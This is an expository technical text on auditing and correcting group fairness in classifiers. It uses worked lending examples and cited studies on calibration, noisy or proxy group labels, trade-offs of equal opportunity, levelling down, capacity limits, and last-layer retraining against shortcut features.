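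The three failures among the small gaps are weak evidence that the correction harms models that are already nearly fair. The gaps grew by only 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points. Narla also changed two things at once by adding a fairness constraint and choosing thresholds for the best balanced accuracy, whereas the original models used the default threshold. In the agricultural loan data, which supplied two of the three failures, the original gradient boosting model predicted that about 2% of each type of business would default, which left little room for a gap. After the correction, it predicted that 16% to 19% would. An unconstrained model with the same aim might have had an even larger gap, but Narla did not test one. The totals also count one set of law school records twice, since two of the eight evaluations used it.

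Leaving out small groups makes the measurement more stable, but people in those groups may still be treated badly. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and warns that an estimate from too few people is not evidence of equal treatment. For demographic parity, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the group size below which a test could not detect any disparity, however large.

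### When unlabelled records mislead

Unlabelled records can reduce sampling error without collecting more labels. The method of Chzhen and colleagues uses them by substituting scores for the missing outcomes, which works only if the scores are calibrated in each group.

Take the lender with two groups of 1,000 again. It accepts people in group 2 with a score of 0.5 or higher. Suppose that half of the 200 people in that group with a score of 0.3 in fact repay, so that there are 100 repayers among them instead of the 60 that the scores imply. The other scores are correct. Then

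$$\text{rate according to the scores} = \frac{330}{420} = 78.6\%, \qquad \text{real rate} = \frac{330}{460} = 71.7\%$$

Group 1's rate is 77.4% at a threshold of 0.7. Group 2's true rate is almost six points lower, although the estimate from the scores is slightly higher. The error comes from people the lender refuses, so checking how many borrowers repay would not reveal it, and more unlabelled records would not correct it.

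### Checking the scores with a few labels

A small labelled sample can reveal the problem. Ji and colleagues use one to recalibrate the score separately in each group, with a curve that has three adjustable parameters:

$$f(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c - a\log r + b\log(1-r)}}$$

If a and b are 1 and c is 0, the score is unchanged. Other values stretch, squeeze or shift it. The method assumes that the groups' parameters are similar, so it uses information from the other groups to estimate the parameters of a group with few labels. It then uses the adjusted scores of the unlabelled records to produce a range of plausible gaps instead of a single figure.

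Ji and colleagues tested this on six datasets by hiding most of the labels and comparing each estimate with the gap in the full test set. With 200 labels, these were the average errors in the estimated true positive rate gap for a neural network, in percentage points:

| Dataset and group attribute | Labels only | Labels and unlabelled records |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 16.3 | 4.3 |
| Bank marketing, age | 16.8 | 4.8 |
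| COMPAS, gender | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| German Credit, gender | 0.7 | 1.6 |

German Credit was an exception for this model, but unlabelled records reduced the error in most of the other comparisons, often by more than half. Ji and colleagues also prove that the average calibration errors in the two groups limit the error in an estimated gap. This limit applies to a gap in accuracy, but the error in a true positive rate can be larger than the average calibration error because the rate's denominator includes only qualified people. In the lender's case, the average calibration error in group 2 is four points, while the group's estimated true positive rate is wrong by almost seven.

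The three-parameter curve may also have the wrong shape. Ji and colleagues found that their intervals became overconfident as they added labels. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) tested this kind of recalibration in simulations where the score's relation to the outcome varied with the group and another characteristic. With 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled records, the 95% intervals contained the real gap only about 70% of the time, and with 1,000 labels, less than 40% of the time. The extra labels narrowed the intervals around a value that made the model look fairer than it was.

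Gao and Gronsbell's own method, Infairness, avoids this. In each group, it fits a flexible regression that predicts the outcome from the score and other useful details, such as age, and then averages the predictions over the unlabelled records. Because the regression always includes the decision as an input, the predicted number of repayers matches the labelled records both among the people the lender accepts and among those it refuses. A true positive rate depends only on those two totals, so the estimate approaches the real rate as the sample grows, even if the regression is wrong about individuals.

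In the lender's group 2, a large random sample of labels would show that 26% of the refused applicants repay, not the 18% that the scores imply. Infairness would apply the 26% to the unlabelled records and get the correct rate of 71.7%. This guarantee covers one decision rule, so a lender comparing several thresholds would have to refit the regression for each one.

Gao and Gronsbell also audited a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, using data from 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. Including the unlabelled records reduced the variance of the estimated gap between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, which makes the interval about a quarter narrower. They found no statistically significant gap.

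The labelled records must be a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones. A bank that sees outcomes only for the people it lends to lacks such a sample and would need to correct for the selection. An organisation that can choose which records to label can pick them at random within each group, so that a small group gets enough labels. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) studies how best to divide a fixed labelling budget between groups.

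### When the group is a guess

Sometimes the data include outcomes but not group membership. American lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race for credit other than mortgages, so they and their regulators often estimate it from surname and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that these estimates mix the groups, which tends to shrink the measured differences between them.

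Suppose the lender uses a threshold of 0.7 for everybody, and a fifth of the repayers in each guessed group belong to the other one. The true positive rates are 77.4% and 54.8% for the real groups, but 72.9% and 59.3% for the guessed groups, so the gap appears to be 13.6 points instead of 22.7. This assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the scores. In car insurance data from North Carolina, Xin and colleagues found that errors in guessed race varied with the racial composition and wealth of an area and were correlated with prices. Such errors can exaggerate a disparity as well as hide one.

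A correction based on guessed groups may still help. If this lender accepts more people with a score of 0.5 in group 2 until the rates calculated from guessed groups match, and then applies the rule to applicants' real groups, the real gap falls from 22.7 to about 8 points. The correction is too weak because the gap measured with guessed groups is smaller than the real one.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for equalised odds, starting from a model's yes-or-no answers. Correcting the model with noisy group records leaves neither the true nor the false positive rate gap larger than before, on two conditions:

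- **Unrelated errors.** Among people with the same outcome and the same real group, errors in the group records are independent of the model's predictions.
- **Limited errors.** For each outcome, the shares of the two groups with the wrong label add up to no more than 100%, and neither share is 100% by itself.

The theorem also requires the organisation to know each person's real group when it makes the decision, so only the records used to choose the correction may be noisy. Awasthi and colleagues expected a similar result for equal opportunity alone but did not prove one.

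The condition on the amount of error is easy to meet, since guesses can be wrong 40% of the time in both groups. Independence is harder to meet. It is plausible if an organisation guesses race from surnames and predicts repayment from income, but much less so if it uses addresses for both. Awasthi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the groups of only those people whose outcomes the model had predicted wrongly, and a moderate amount of this noise greatly increased the gaps on the Adult dataset.

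Awasthi and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, a model that predicted drug use among 1,885 people. They guessed gender from two personality traits and were wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, the correction reduced the true positive rate gap from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the false positive rate gap from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the true positive rate gap hardly changed and the false positive rate gap grew from 5.2 to 7.3 points, which they attribute to the small sample.

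Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, do without the independence condition and calculate the largest gap that the guesses could be hiding. Their method needs no records that contain both the real group and the outcome. If the guesses are wrong equally often in each direction, the bound is

$$|\text{real gap}| \le |\text{gap between guessed groups}| + u\left(\frac{1}{q_1} + \frac{1}{q_2}\right)$$

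where u is the share of all people wrongly placed in each group, and $q_g$ is the share who are in guessed group g and have Y = 1. With the lender's shares of 0.31 and 0.21, guesses that are 96% accurate could hide a gap of 16 points even if the guessed groups have identical rates. That is the worst case, and the real gap would usually be smaller. Making the guessed groups' rates equal minimises this worst case only if the errors are balanced. If more people are wrongly placed in one group than in the other, the safest rule leaves some gap between the guessed groups.

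### When people report their group privately

An organisation could instead ask people for their group in a way that protects their privacy. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) uses randomised response, which records either a person's real group or another one, depending on chance. With two groups, each record might have a 75% chance of being correct. Nobody can then be certain of any one person's group, but the organisation knows the error rate exactly.

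The lender can't treat the recorded groups as the real ones. Suppose it uses a threshold of 0.7 for people recorded in group 1 and 0.5 for people recorded in group 2. A quarter of each real group is recorded in the wrong group and so faces the other group's threshold. The true positive rates are then 81.5% in group 1 and 72.6% in group 2, although the same thresholds would nearly equalise them if the records were correct.

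Mozannar and colleagues use the known error rate to work backwards. The lender really has 620 repayers in group 1 and 420 in group 2, but on average its records would show

$$0.75 \times 620 + 0.25 \times 420 = 570, \qquad 0.25 \times 620 + 0.75 \times 420 = 470$$

Solving these two equations recovers the actual totals. Doing the same for the repayers who pass the threshold gives the actual true positive rates. A modified version of Hardt and colleagues' linear program then chooses each group's correction, allowing for some people getting the one meant for the other group. The original model must not have used the recorded group, or its predictions would depend on the noise.

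Privacy makes the estimates less precise. In Mozannar and colleagues' worst-case bound, matching the precision of perfect records requires about five times as many people if the records are right 75% of the time, and 81 times as many if they are right only 60% of the time.

Some organisations make the question optional instead. Mozannar and colleagues show that an organisation can still estimate the true positive rates reliably from the people who answer if the model ignores group membership and the chance of answering depends only on a person's group and outcome. If repayers with weak credit histories were less likely to answer than other repayers in their group, the second condition would fail and the estimated true positive rate would be too high.

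## Who bears the cost when true positive rates are made equal?

Even thresholds set on perfect records move costs from some people to others. Suppose the lender with two groups of 1,000 knows its rates exactly. It keeps the threshold at 0.7 for group 1 and lowers it to 0.5 for group 2, skipping the small lottery that would make the rates match to the decimal:

| | Group 1, threshold 0.7 | Group 2, threshold 0.7 | Group 2, threshold 0.5 |
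|---|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 600 | 300 | 500 |
| True positive rate | 77.4% | 54.8% | 78.6% |
| False positive rate | 31.6% | 12.1% | 29.3% |
| Defaults among people accepted | 20% | 23.3% | 34% |

The lower threshold brings 200 more loans to group 2, half to people who repay and half to people who default. The groups' error rates are now similar, but an approved applicant in group 2 is much more likely to default than one in group 1.

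### Why equal error rates give unequal precision

Precision is the share of accepted people who have Y = 1, here 80% in group 1 and 66% in group 2. It depends on the two error rates and the base rate:

$$\frac{\text{precision}_g}{1-\text{precision}_g} = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid G=g)}{P(Y=0 \mid G=g)} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}_g}{\text{false positive rate}_g}$$

The first factor on the right is 620/380, or 1.63, in group 1 and 420/580, or 0.72, in group 2. If the groups have the same true and false positive rates, the second factor is the same for both, so their precision must differ. Precision can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the rule accepts no defaulters, which makes precision 100% in both groups. Under a rule that accepts no defaulters, a refused applicant is still more likely to be a repayer in the group with the higher base rate, unless the rule also accepts every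 repayer. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) therefore lists only equal base rates and a perfect predictor as exceptions, and attributes the result to Chouldechova and to Kleinberg and others.

Equal opportunity doesn't restrict the false positive rate, so it can coexist with equal precision, but group 1's false positive rate would have to be 2.25 times group 2's. If this lender had a true positive rate of 77.4% and a precision of 80% in both groups, group 2's false positive rate would have to be 14%, and the lowest rate achievable with its scores is about 28%. The lender could satisfy both criteria by lending only to people with a score of 0.9, approving all of them in group 2 and a random 49% of them in group 1. Both true positive rates would then be 21.4%, and almost 490 repayers who qualified under the single threshold would lose their loans.

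Other pairs of criteria also conflict. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that satisfying both demographic parity and equal precision requires true positive rates in inverse proportion to the base rates, so group 2's repayers would have to be accepted at 1.48 times the rate of group 1's. Demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold only if the true and false positive rates are the same, so that the decision is unrelated to who repays.

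Kleinberg and others proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof. Write $\mu_g$ for the base rate. A calibrated score satisfies

$$(1-\mu_g)\, E[R \mid Y=0, G=g] = \mu_g\, E[1-R \mid Y=1, G=g]$$

because both sides equal the group's average of R(1 − R). The lender's defaulters have an average score of 0.45 in group 1 and 0.29 in group 2, while its repayers fall short of a perfect score of 1 by an average of 0.27 and 0.40. If both averages were the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation could hold only with both at zero. Every repayer would then have a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0.

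A score can sometimes equalise one of these averages and stay calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues do this by making the score worse for the better-served group, replacing the scores of a random share of its members with the group's base rate. This method can't equalise the repayers' shortfalls for this lender. Even if everybody in group 1 were given its base rate of 0.62, the repayers would fall short by only 0.38, still less than group 2's 0.40. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem with the COMPAS reoffending data. On income data they could equalise the averages for people with high incomes, but the difference between the groups' false positive rates grew. They suggest it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to aim for a weakened version of both.

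Separate thresholds leave the scores calibrated, so the difference between the groups appears only in the decisions. An investor who buys the approved loans without seeing the scores has a reason to ask for each borrower's group.

### Does the lender pay for poor prediction?

Hardt and colleagues regard the lender's loss of profit as an advantage of their criterion. A lender that only maximises profit may not bother to predict repayment well in a small group, and then refuses people who would repay because it can't identify them. Under equal opportunity, it has to accept the same share of repayers in that group as in any other, so its poor predictions reduce its own profit, and it can limit the loss by collecting better data. Equalised odds gives a much stronger incentive to do this, because one badly predicted group, however small, limits how accurately the lender can make decisions about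 all the others.

The two-group lender allows a test. Suppose it could buy data that divide the 200 people with a score of 0.5 in one of the groups into 100 with a score of 0.8 and 100 with a score of 0.2. These are the gains in its expected profit, with the best thresholds in each case:

| Better data on | No constraint | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | $20,000 | $35,800 |
| Group 1 | $20,000 | $8,600 |

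Equal opportunity makes data on group 2 worth almost twice as much, as the argument predicts. But it makes data on group 1 worth less than half as much, because better predictions for group 1 widen the gap that the lender has to close. So the criterion redirects the lender's effort towards the worse-served group, but may not increase the total effort. The effect also depends on prices. With the first bank's prices, this lender can equalise the rates without losing money, and data on group 2 are worth the same with or without the constraint.

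Borrowers who default are also harmed. Hardt and colleagues concede that equal opportunity makes it easier for defaulters to get loans if they belong to a minority, but they don't count this as a harm, as Yang, Chang and Chen do in *Fairness May Backfire* (2026). A default damages the borrower's credit record, and a rise in defaults can make the whole group look riskier. Half of the people in group 2 with a score of 0.5 will default. If a default hurts a borrower more than a repaid loan helps, the extra loans leave group 2 worse off on average, even though its true positive rate has gone up.

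### Levelling down

The opposite worry is that equalising the rates helps nobody. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" for cases where a system reaches equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. For example, if a cancer screening model misses more cancers in one group than in another, a hospital can equalise the rates by missing more cancers in the other group.

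When the first bank had only yes-or-no answers, it similarly closed its gap by refusing people in group a, without making any extra loans to group b.

Pure levelling down is less likely when decisions use scores and each group has its own threshold. Yang and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are exact and vary continuously, narrowing the gap with the smallest loss never lowers the true positive rate of the worse-served group and never raises that of the better-served group, because the two thresholds shift in opposite directions. Within each group, precision moves in the opposite direction to the true positive rate, as in the lender's table. The two-group lender could level down without losing profit at the first bank's prices only because 300 people in group 1 had exactly the break-even score.

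The result doesn't hold if the rule can't use group membership, because a stricter threshold for applicants who resemble group 1 also rejects some members of group 2. Suppose the lender refuses 100 repayers it used to accept, 80 from group 1 and 20 from group 2. The true positive rates fall to 64.5% for group 1 and 50% for group 2, and the gap shrinks from 22.7 points to 14.5. Yang and colleagues show that both rates can also rise. Which happens depends on how each group's members are distributed over the features.

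### Floors, tolerances and second looks

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equal true positive rates with minimum ones. With a floor of 75%, the lender could leave group 1 at 77.4% but would have to raise group 2's rate by accepting 170 people with a score of 0.5. It couldn't comply by refusing people in group 1. However, somebody has to choose the floor, and 85 of the 170 new borrowers would still default.

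A tolerance has a more modest effect. If the lender accepts a gap of five points, it lends to about 74 additional defaulters in group 2 instead of 95. It also denies loans to about 21 repayers who would have received them under exact equality. Unlike a floor, a tolerance still permits levelling down.

The lender could also postpone the uncertain decisions and ask for more information. Suppose a loan officer reviews the 200 people in group 2 with a score of 0.5 and correctly judges 80% of the repayers and 80% of the defaulters. Group 2's true positive rate rises to 73.8%, and only 22.5% of its accepted applicants default, compared with 34% under the lower threshold. This works only if the officer learns something that the score doesn't include. If the officer also reviews the 200 people in group 1 with that score, group 1's rate rises to 90.3% and the gap is 16.5 points. Reviewing only group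 2 leaves a gap of 3.6 points, but puts the paperwork and delay on that group alone.

### When places are limited

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) raises a question about floors: if being turned down is the harm, why not accept everyone? The usual answer is that there aren't enough places. The paper distinguishes losses that scarcity makes unavoidable from those that a fairness method adds.

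Suppose the lender has money for only 900 loans, the number it makes with a threshold of 0.7 for everybody. To equalise the true positive rates, it must move about 98 loans from group 1 to group 2, which brings both rates to 66.4%. About 68 repayers in group 1 lose their loans and 49 in group 2 gain one. The incentive argument is weaker here, because part of the harm from poor prediction falls on other applicants. The lender could not meet a floor of 75%, which would take about 1,049 loans.

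Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, study fixed capacity with one threshold for everyone, which they choose for legal reasons. In their setting, a "yes" means an intervention, such as a hospital bed for a high-risk patient. They first find the threshold τ that minimises

$$\alpha \cdot \text{false negative rate} + \beta \cdot \text{false positive rate} + \gamma \cdot \text{true positive rate gap}$$

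where the false negative rate is the share of high-risk people the rule misses and the weights express the organisation's priorities. If that threshold would select more people than there are places, they raise it until the number fits. Across their datasets, capacity determined the final threshold in more than 80% of the configurations they tried. With places for 25% of people, their rule found between 41% and 70% of the high-risk cases, while standard fairness methods that ignored capacity became almost useless.

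Singh and colleagues conclude that capacity dominates ethical priorities, but this follows partly from using a single threshold. Once the places run out, only one threshold fills them exactly, so changing the weights has no effect. The lender with 900 loans would have to use a threshold of 0.7, which leaves a gap of 22.7 points. If it set a separate threshold for each group, it could still choose how to divide the loans between them, as in the example with equal rates of 66.4%.

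### Lotteries and equal treatment

The lender's exact solution refuses about ten of the 200 people in group 2 with a score of 0.5, chosen at random. Those ten may reasonably ask why they were less deserving than the other 190, and the lender has no answer. Pleiss and colleagues make the same objection to their own method, which withholds information about randomly chosen people. They expect most practitioners to reject coin tosses in health care or criminal justice, even if the result is fair on average. In practice, a person who loses the draw can also reapply for another draw unless the lender keeps the first result.

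A lottery is easier to defend when it only breaks ties. The lender knows nothing that separates the 200 people, so any other way of picking ten, such as by date of application, would be just as arbitrary. This defence doesn't apply to Pleiss and colleagues' method, or to a lottery between two distant thresholds, because in those cases the lender ignores useful information about people.

Finer scores would remove the lottery, but the lender would still treat equally creditworthy people differently depending on their group. It refuses all 200 people in group 1 with a score of 0.5, although they are exactly as likely to repay as people it accepts in group 2. This conflicts with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that individual and group fairness don't conflict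 in principle, and that the clash comes from applying fairness measures without asking what causes the unfairness in a particular case.

Lending records may not be enough to answer that question. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical data on scores, groups and outcomes. In one, people get lower scores because of a proxy for their group, such as the language they speak at home. In the other, the score depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. Using separate thresholds looks like removing profiling in the first case and like affirmative action in the second, but no test that uses only those three variables can tell the cases apart.

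### Six corrections at an Ontario college

McConvey and colleagues examined who bears the consequences of errors in practice, using records of 168,550 first-semester students at a college in Ontario. Their model predicts whether a student will complete the programme in the permitted time, and advisors contact those predicted not to. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom nobody contacts, so a positive prediction, unlike a loan approval, can directly disadvantage the student. A false negative is a successful student who takes up an advisor's time.

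They applied six corrections to the finished model, one attribute at a time, and tested them on 42,138 records. Not all of the methods set thresholds. One chooses a single threshold for everybody, and another sets a threshold per group so that half of each group gets a favourable prediction. A third fits a new regression to each group's scores. The other three change selected predictions. Four of the methods produced these results, with each cell showing the rate before and after the correction:

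| Method and group | Struggling students missed | Successful students wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bias scores, women | 56.1% → 83.7% | 3.4% → 0.2% |
| Bias scores, men | 40.6% → 73.4% | 6.9% → 0.5% |
| Equal-share thresholds, domestic | 43.8% → 16.4% | 7.9% → 37.1% |
| Equal-share thresholds, international | 56.3% → 8.7% | 1.9% → 50.0% |
| Reject option, domestic | 43.8% → 38.4% | 7.9% → 11.7% |
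| Reject option, international | 56.3% → 58.2% | 1.9% → 1.7% |
| Bias mitigation, domestic | 43.8% → 43.8% | 7.9% → 7.9% |
| Bias mitigation, international | 56.3% → 77.3% | 1.9% → 1.0% |

The bias-score method, which flips predictions it estimates to be unfair, comes closest to testing equal opportunity. It reduced the true positive rate gap between women and men from 3.5 points to 0.3 by predicting success for nearly everyone, which removed most struggling students from the advisors' lists. The original gap was already within the method's five-point limit, so the method probably changed so many predictions because of the 42 students of unknown gender in the test data, whose true positive rate was only 67%.

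The equal-share thresholds, by contrast, found far more of the struggling students but also flagged about half of the student body. At a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have about 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term. McConvey and colleagues describe this as equalising harm. With enough advisors, though, missing fewer struggling students would be a benefit.

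The model already predicted success more often for international students (91.6%) than for domestic students (75.6%), and the reject-option and bias-mitigation methods both favoured international students. The researchers' implementations assumed that the smallest group was the disadvantaged one. The reject-option method, which changes predictions close to the threshold, widened the gap to 92.1% against 71.3%. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and left more struggling international students without help.

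When McConvey and colleagues instead treated the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged, the reject-option method narrowed the difference from 16.1 points to 8.6, but it missed more struggling domestic students than before. With the groups defined this way, bias mitigation changed nothing. The other two methods, the single threshold and the separate regressions, had little effect in any version the researchers report in detail.

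McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that improve dashboard figures while the errors that affect people persist or get worse. The bias-score result fits this description well. But the study used a replica of the college's model and the researchers' own versions of six methods, none of which was Hardt and colleagues' procedure for equal opportunity. The study is therefore better evidence about the choices an organisation can get wrong, such as which group to treat as disadvantaged, than about the harm from separate thresholds.

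## What can no threshold recover from a poor score or representation?

Separate thresholds use only a person's score and group, so they cannot bring back information that the model left out of the score. This limit has an exact form. Write I(A; B | G) for the mutual information between A and B within groups, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The model computes the score R from the features X and perhaps the group, and the rule computes the decision from the score, the group and perhaps a random draw. It follows that

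$$I(\hat{Y};Y \mid G) \;\le\; I(R;Y \mid G) \;\le\; I(X;Y \mid G)$$

Changing the threshold affects only the left-hand term. If the score contains no information about repayment within a group, the middle term is zero. Every rule then accepts that group's repayers and defaulters at equal rates, which places the group on the diagonal of the ROC graph.

A threshold also leaves the order of people within a group unchanged. In group b of the first invented bank, eight of the 50 repayers have a score of 0.2, as do 32 defaulters. The bank can lend to some or all of these 40 people, but it can't pick out the eight repayers. Suppose all eight are self-employed people whose steady income the model didn't account for. A better model would give them high scores, and the bank could then raise the group's true positive rate from 56% to 72% without lending to any more defaulters. With the present score,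 reaching 72% means lending to about five more defaulters.

### Equal rates on unequal curves

The ranking can also be much better in one group than in another. Suppose two groups have these ROC curves:

$$\text{TPR} = \text{FPR}^{1/4} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{TPR} = \text{FPR}^{1/2}$$

To reach a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%, the lender has to accept a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.8⁴, or 41%, in the group with the higher curve and 0.8², or 64%, in the other. If each group has 500 repayers and 500 defaulters, the lender accepts 400 repayers from each, along with 205 defaulters from one group and 320 from the other. Equal opportunity holds exactly, so an audit of true positive rates would not reveal this difference.

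The lender could choose a stricter threshold for the group with the lower curve to bring its false positive rate down to 41% as well. But that group's true positive rate would then be only 64%.

A common measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. Within these two groups, it is 0.80 and 0.67. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so separate thresholds don't change it. A difference in AUC between groups is therefore evidence of a problem that thresholds don't correct. However, equal AUCs don't guarantee equal curves, because two curves with the same area may cross.

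### A classifier that keeps only the group

Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which a very accurate classifier becomes worthless after correction. Half of all people have Y = 1. The group, coded 0 or 1, matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε, and one other feature, X, matches it with probability 1 − 2ε. Among people with the same outcome, the group and X are independent. With ε = 0.05, the group matches the outcome 95% of the time and X 90% of the time. In a population of 2,000:

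| Group | X | People | With Y = 1 | Probability that Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 860 | 855 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0 | 140 | 95 | 0.679 |
| 0 | 1 | 140 | 45 | 0.321 |
| 0 | 0 | 860 | 5 | 0.006 |

The most accurate yes-or-no classifier accepts everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, regardless of X. It is wrong about only 5% of people, but its true positive rate is 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0.

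Suppose an organisation has only these answers and wants to correct them. Everyone within a group has the same answer, so the organisation can only accept a random share of each group. The true and false positive rates in each group both equal the share accepted. Equal opportunity therefore requires the organisation to accept the same share of both groups. Since half of the population has Y = 1, the organisation is wrong about 50% of people whichever share it picks.

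Accepting everyone with X = 1 would have been far better. This rule misclassifies 10% of people, and in both groups it has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It satisfies both equal opportunity and equalised odds, and no rule that satisfies either criterion makes fewer mistakes here.

The organisation can still use the probabilities in the last column to accept exactly the people with X = 1, by setting the threshold at 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0. Chzhen and colleagues' formula leads to the same decisions, since θ = 0.3 gives thresholds of 0.73 and 0.07. The example is therefore consistent with Hardt and colleagues' theorem. The classifier lost the information needed to separate people by X when it rounded both 0.994 and 0.679 to yes, and both 0.321 and 0.006 to no.

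Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, use this example to argue for correcting unfairness during training. They drew 5,000 people from the distribution with ε = 0.1 and trained a logistic regression with a penalty for treating the groups differently. As they increased the penalty, the model relied less on the group, until its predictions depended entirely on X. But they compared this method with correcting the model's yes-or-no answers, not with setting thresholds on its probabilities. The log odds in this example are the sum of one term for the group and one for X, which is the form that logistic regression fits, so a separate threshold for each group on the unpenalised model's probabilities would also have recovered X.

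### When the score loses the same information

A numeric score can be no more informative than a yes or a no. Support vector machines train with the hinge loss, which rewards a model for putting each person on the correct side of a boundary by a fixed margin. In Woodworth and colleagues' example, the best possible output under this loss is +1 for everybody in group 1 and −1 for everybody in group 0, so the score contains only the person's group. The squared loss instead rewards accurate probabilities, so an unrestricted model with enough data would learn all four probabilities.

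Woodworth and colleagues also show that a restricted model can fail under the squared loss. Keep the same population, but let a linear model use only one of the two features. The group predicts the outcome slightly better, so the model with the lowest squared error uses it and ignores X:

$$R = 0.05 + 0.9\,G$$

Everyone in group 1 gets a score of 0.95 and everyone in group 0 gets 0.05. These scores are calibrated, but they can't distinguish between members of the same group. The best correction is again a constant, with a squared error of 0.25. A model that used only X would have had a squared error of 0.09 and treated both groups alike.

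A milder restriction can have the same effect. Developers often limit the size of a model's weights to stop it from fitting noise. With ε = 0.1 and a limit of 0.3 on the sum of the absolute weights, the best model puts all its weight on the group and none on X. No processing of the resulting score can recover X, so an organisation that receives it has to ask for a new score. Cruz and Hardt found no such failure in their experiments on tabular data, so the constructed cases are poor evidence of how often this happens.

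### Missing, lost or unused

A neural network computes its score in stages. Its layers turn the input x into a representation h(x), typically hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a final layer combines these into one score:

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}$$

If the score ranks people badly, the useful information may be missing from the input, as when a credit file omits years of punctual rent payments. Fixing that requires new data. The network's layers may also have discarded the information before producing the representation h(x), in which case the network usually has to be retrained. If h(x) does contain the information but the final layer's weights, w, give it too little influence, changing only w and b may be enough.

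A model that leaves information unused often also relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no real connection to it. Suppose a network's log odds are c + 2s, where c is real evidence of disease and s is a shortcut. If s is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, every man's log odds rise by 2, and a higher threshold for men cancels this exactly. But a shortcut may also vary within a group, and then a single threshold for that group can't cancel it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal markers that particular hospitals place on their X-rays.

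If s indicates such a marker, a patient with c = 1 and no marker has log odds of 1, while a patient of the same sex with c = −0.5 and a marker has log odds of 1.5. The patient with less evidence of disease ranks higher whatever the threshold. Changing the weight on s from 2 to 0 would rank the two patients correctly.

### Retraining only the final layer

Kirichenko and colleagues test whether a representation contains unused information by replacing the network's final layer with one trained on held-out records in which the shortcut doesn't predict the outcome. The other layers stay fixed, so this amounts to an ordinary logistic regression on h(x). If the new layer separates the outcomes well, the representation must already have contained the information.

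They tested this on four standard datasets, two of images and two of text. Each has a known shortcut:

- **Waterbirds:** The network classifies birds as land birds or waterbirds, and the background is the shortcut.
- **CelebA:** The network classifies hair as blond or not, and gender is the shortcut. Blond men make up only 1% of the data.
- **MultiNLI:** The network decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Negation words are the shortcut.
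- **CivilComments:** The network detects toxic comments, and mentions of religion, race or gender are the shortcut.

They measured accuracy for each combination of outcome and shortcut, such as blond men, and reported the worst one alongside the average:

| Dataset | Worst combination, before | Worst combination, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
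| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new final layer raised accuracy for the worst combination on every dataset and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. On CelebA, the network correctly classified at least 88.3% of blond men and at least 88.3% of men who were not blond. But a lower threshold for men would also have raised accuracy for blond men. The table doesn't include separate thresholds, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better ranking within each gender.

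In a more direct test of the representation, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds photographs in which the background always matched the bird. On photographs where the two could differ, its worst accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94% without retraining. It had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but the background overrode them in its predictions. It may have learned about birds during its earlier training on a large general collection of photographs.

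In a further experiment, a representation did lose information. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half (another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck). The bottom half determined the correct answer, but in the training images the top digit always matched that answer. The networks relied entirely on the top digit and were wrong every time the two halves disagreed.

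When the bottom half showed a digit or clothing, a new final layer recovered it with high accuracy, so the network had kept that information without using it. The new layer could not reliably recover cars and trucks. A network trained on the bottom half alone could classify them, so the input contained the information and the original network must have lost it, at least in any form a linear layer can use. When the digit matched only 99% of the training images instead of all of them, a new final layer recovered even cars and trucks almost as well as the network trained on the bottom half alone.

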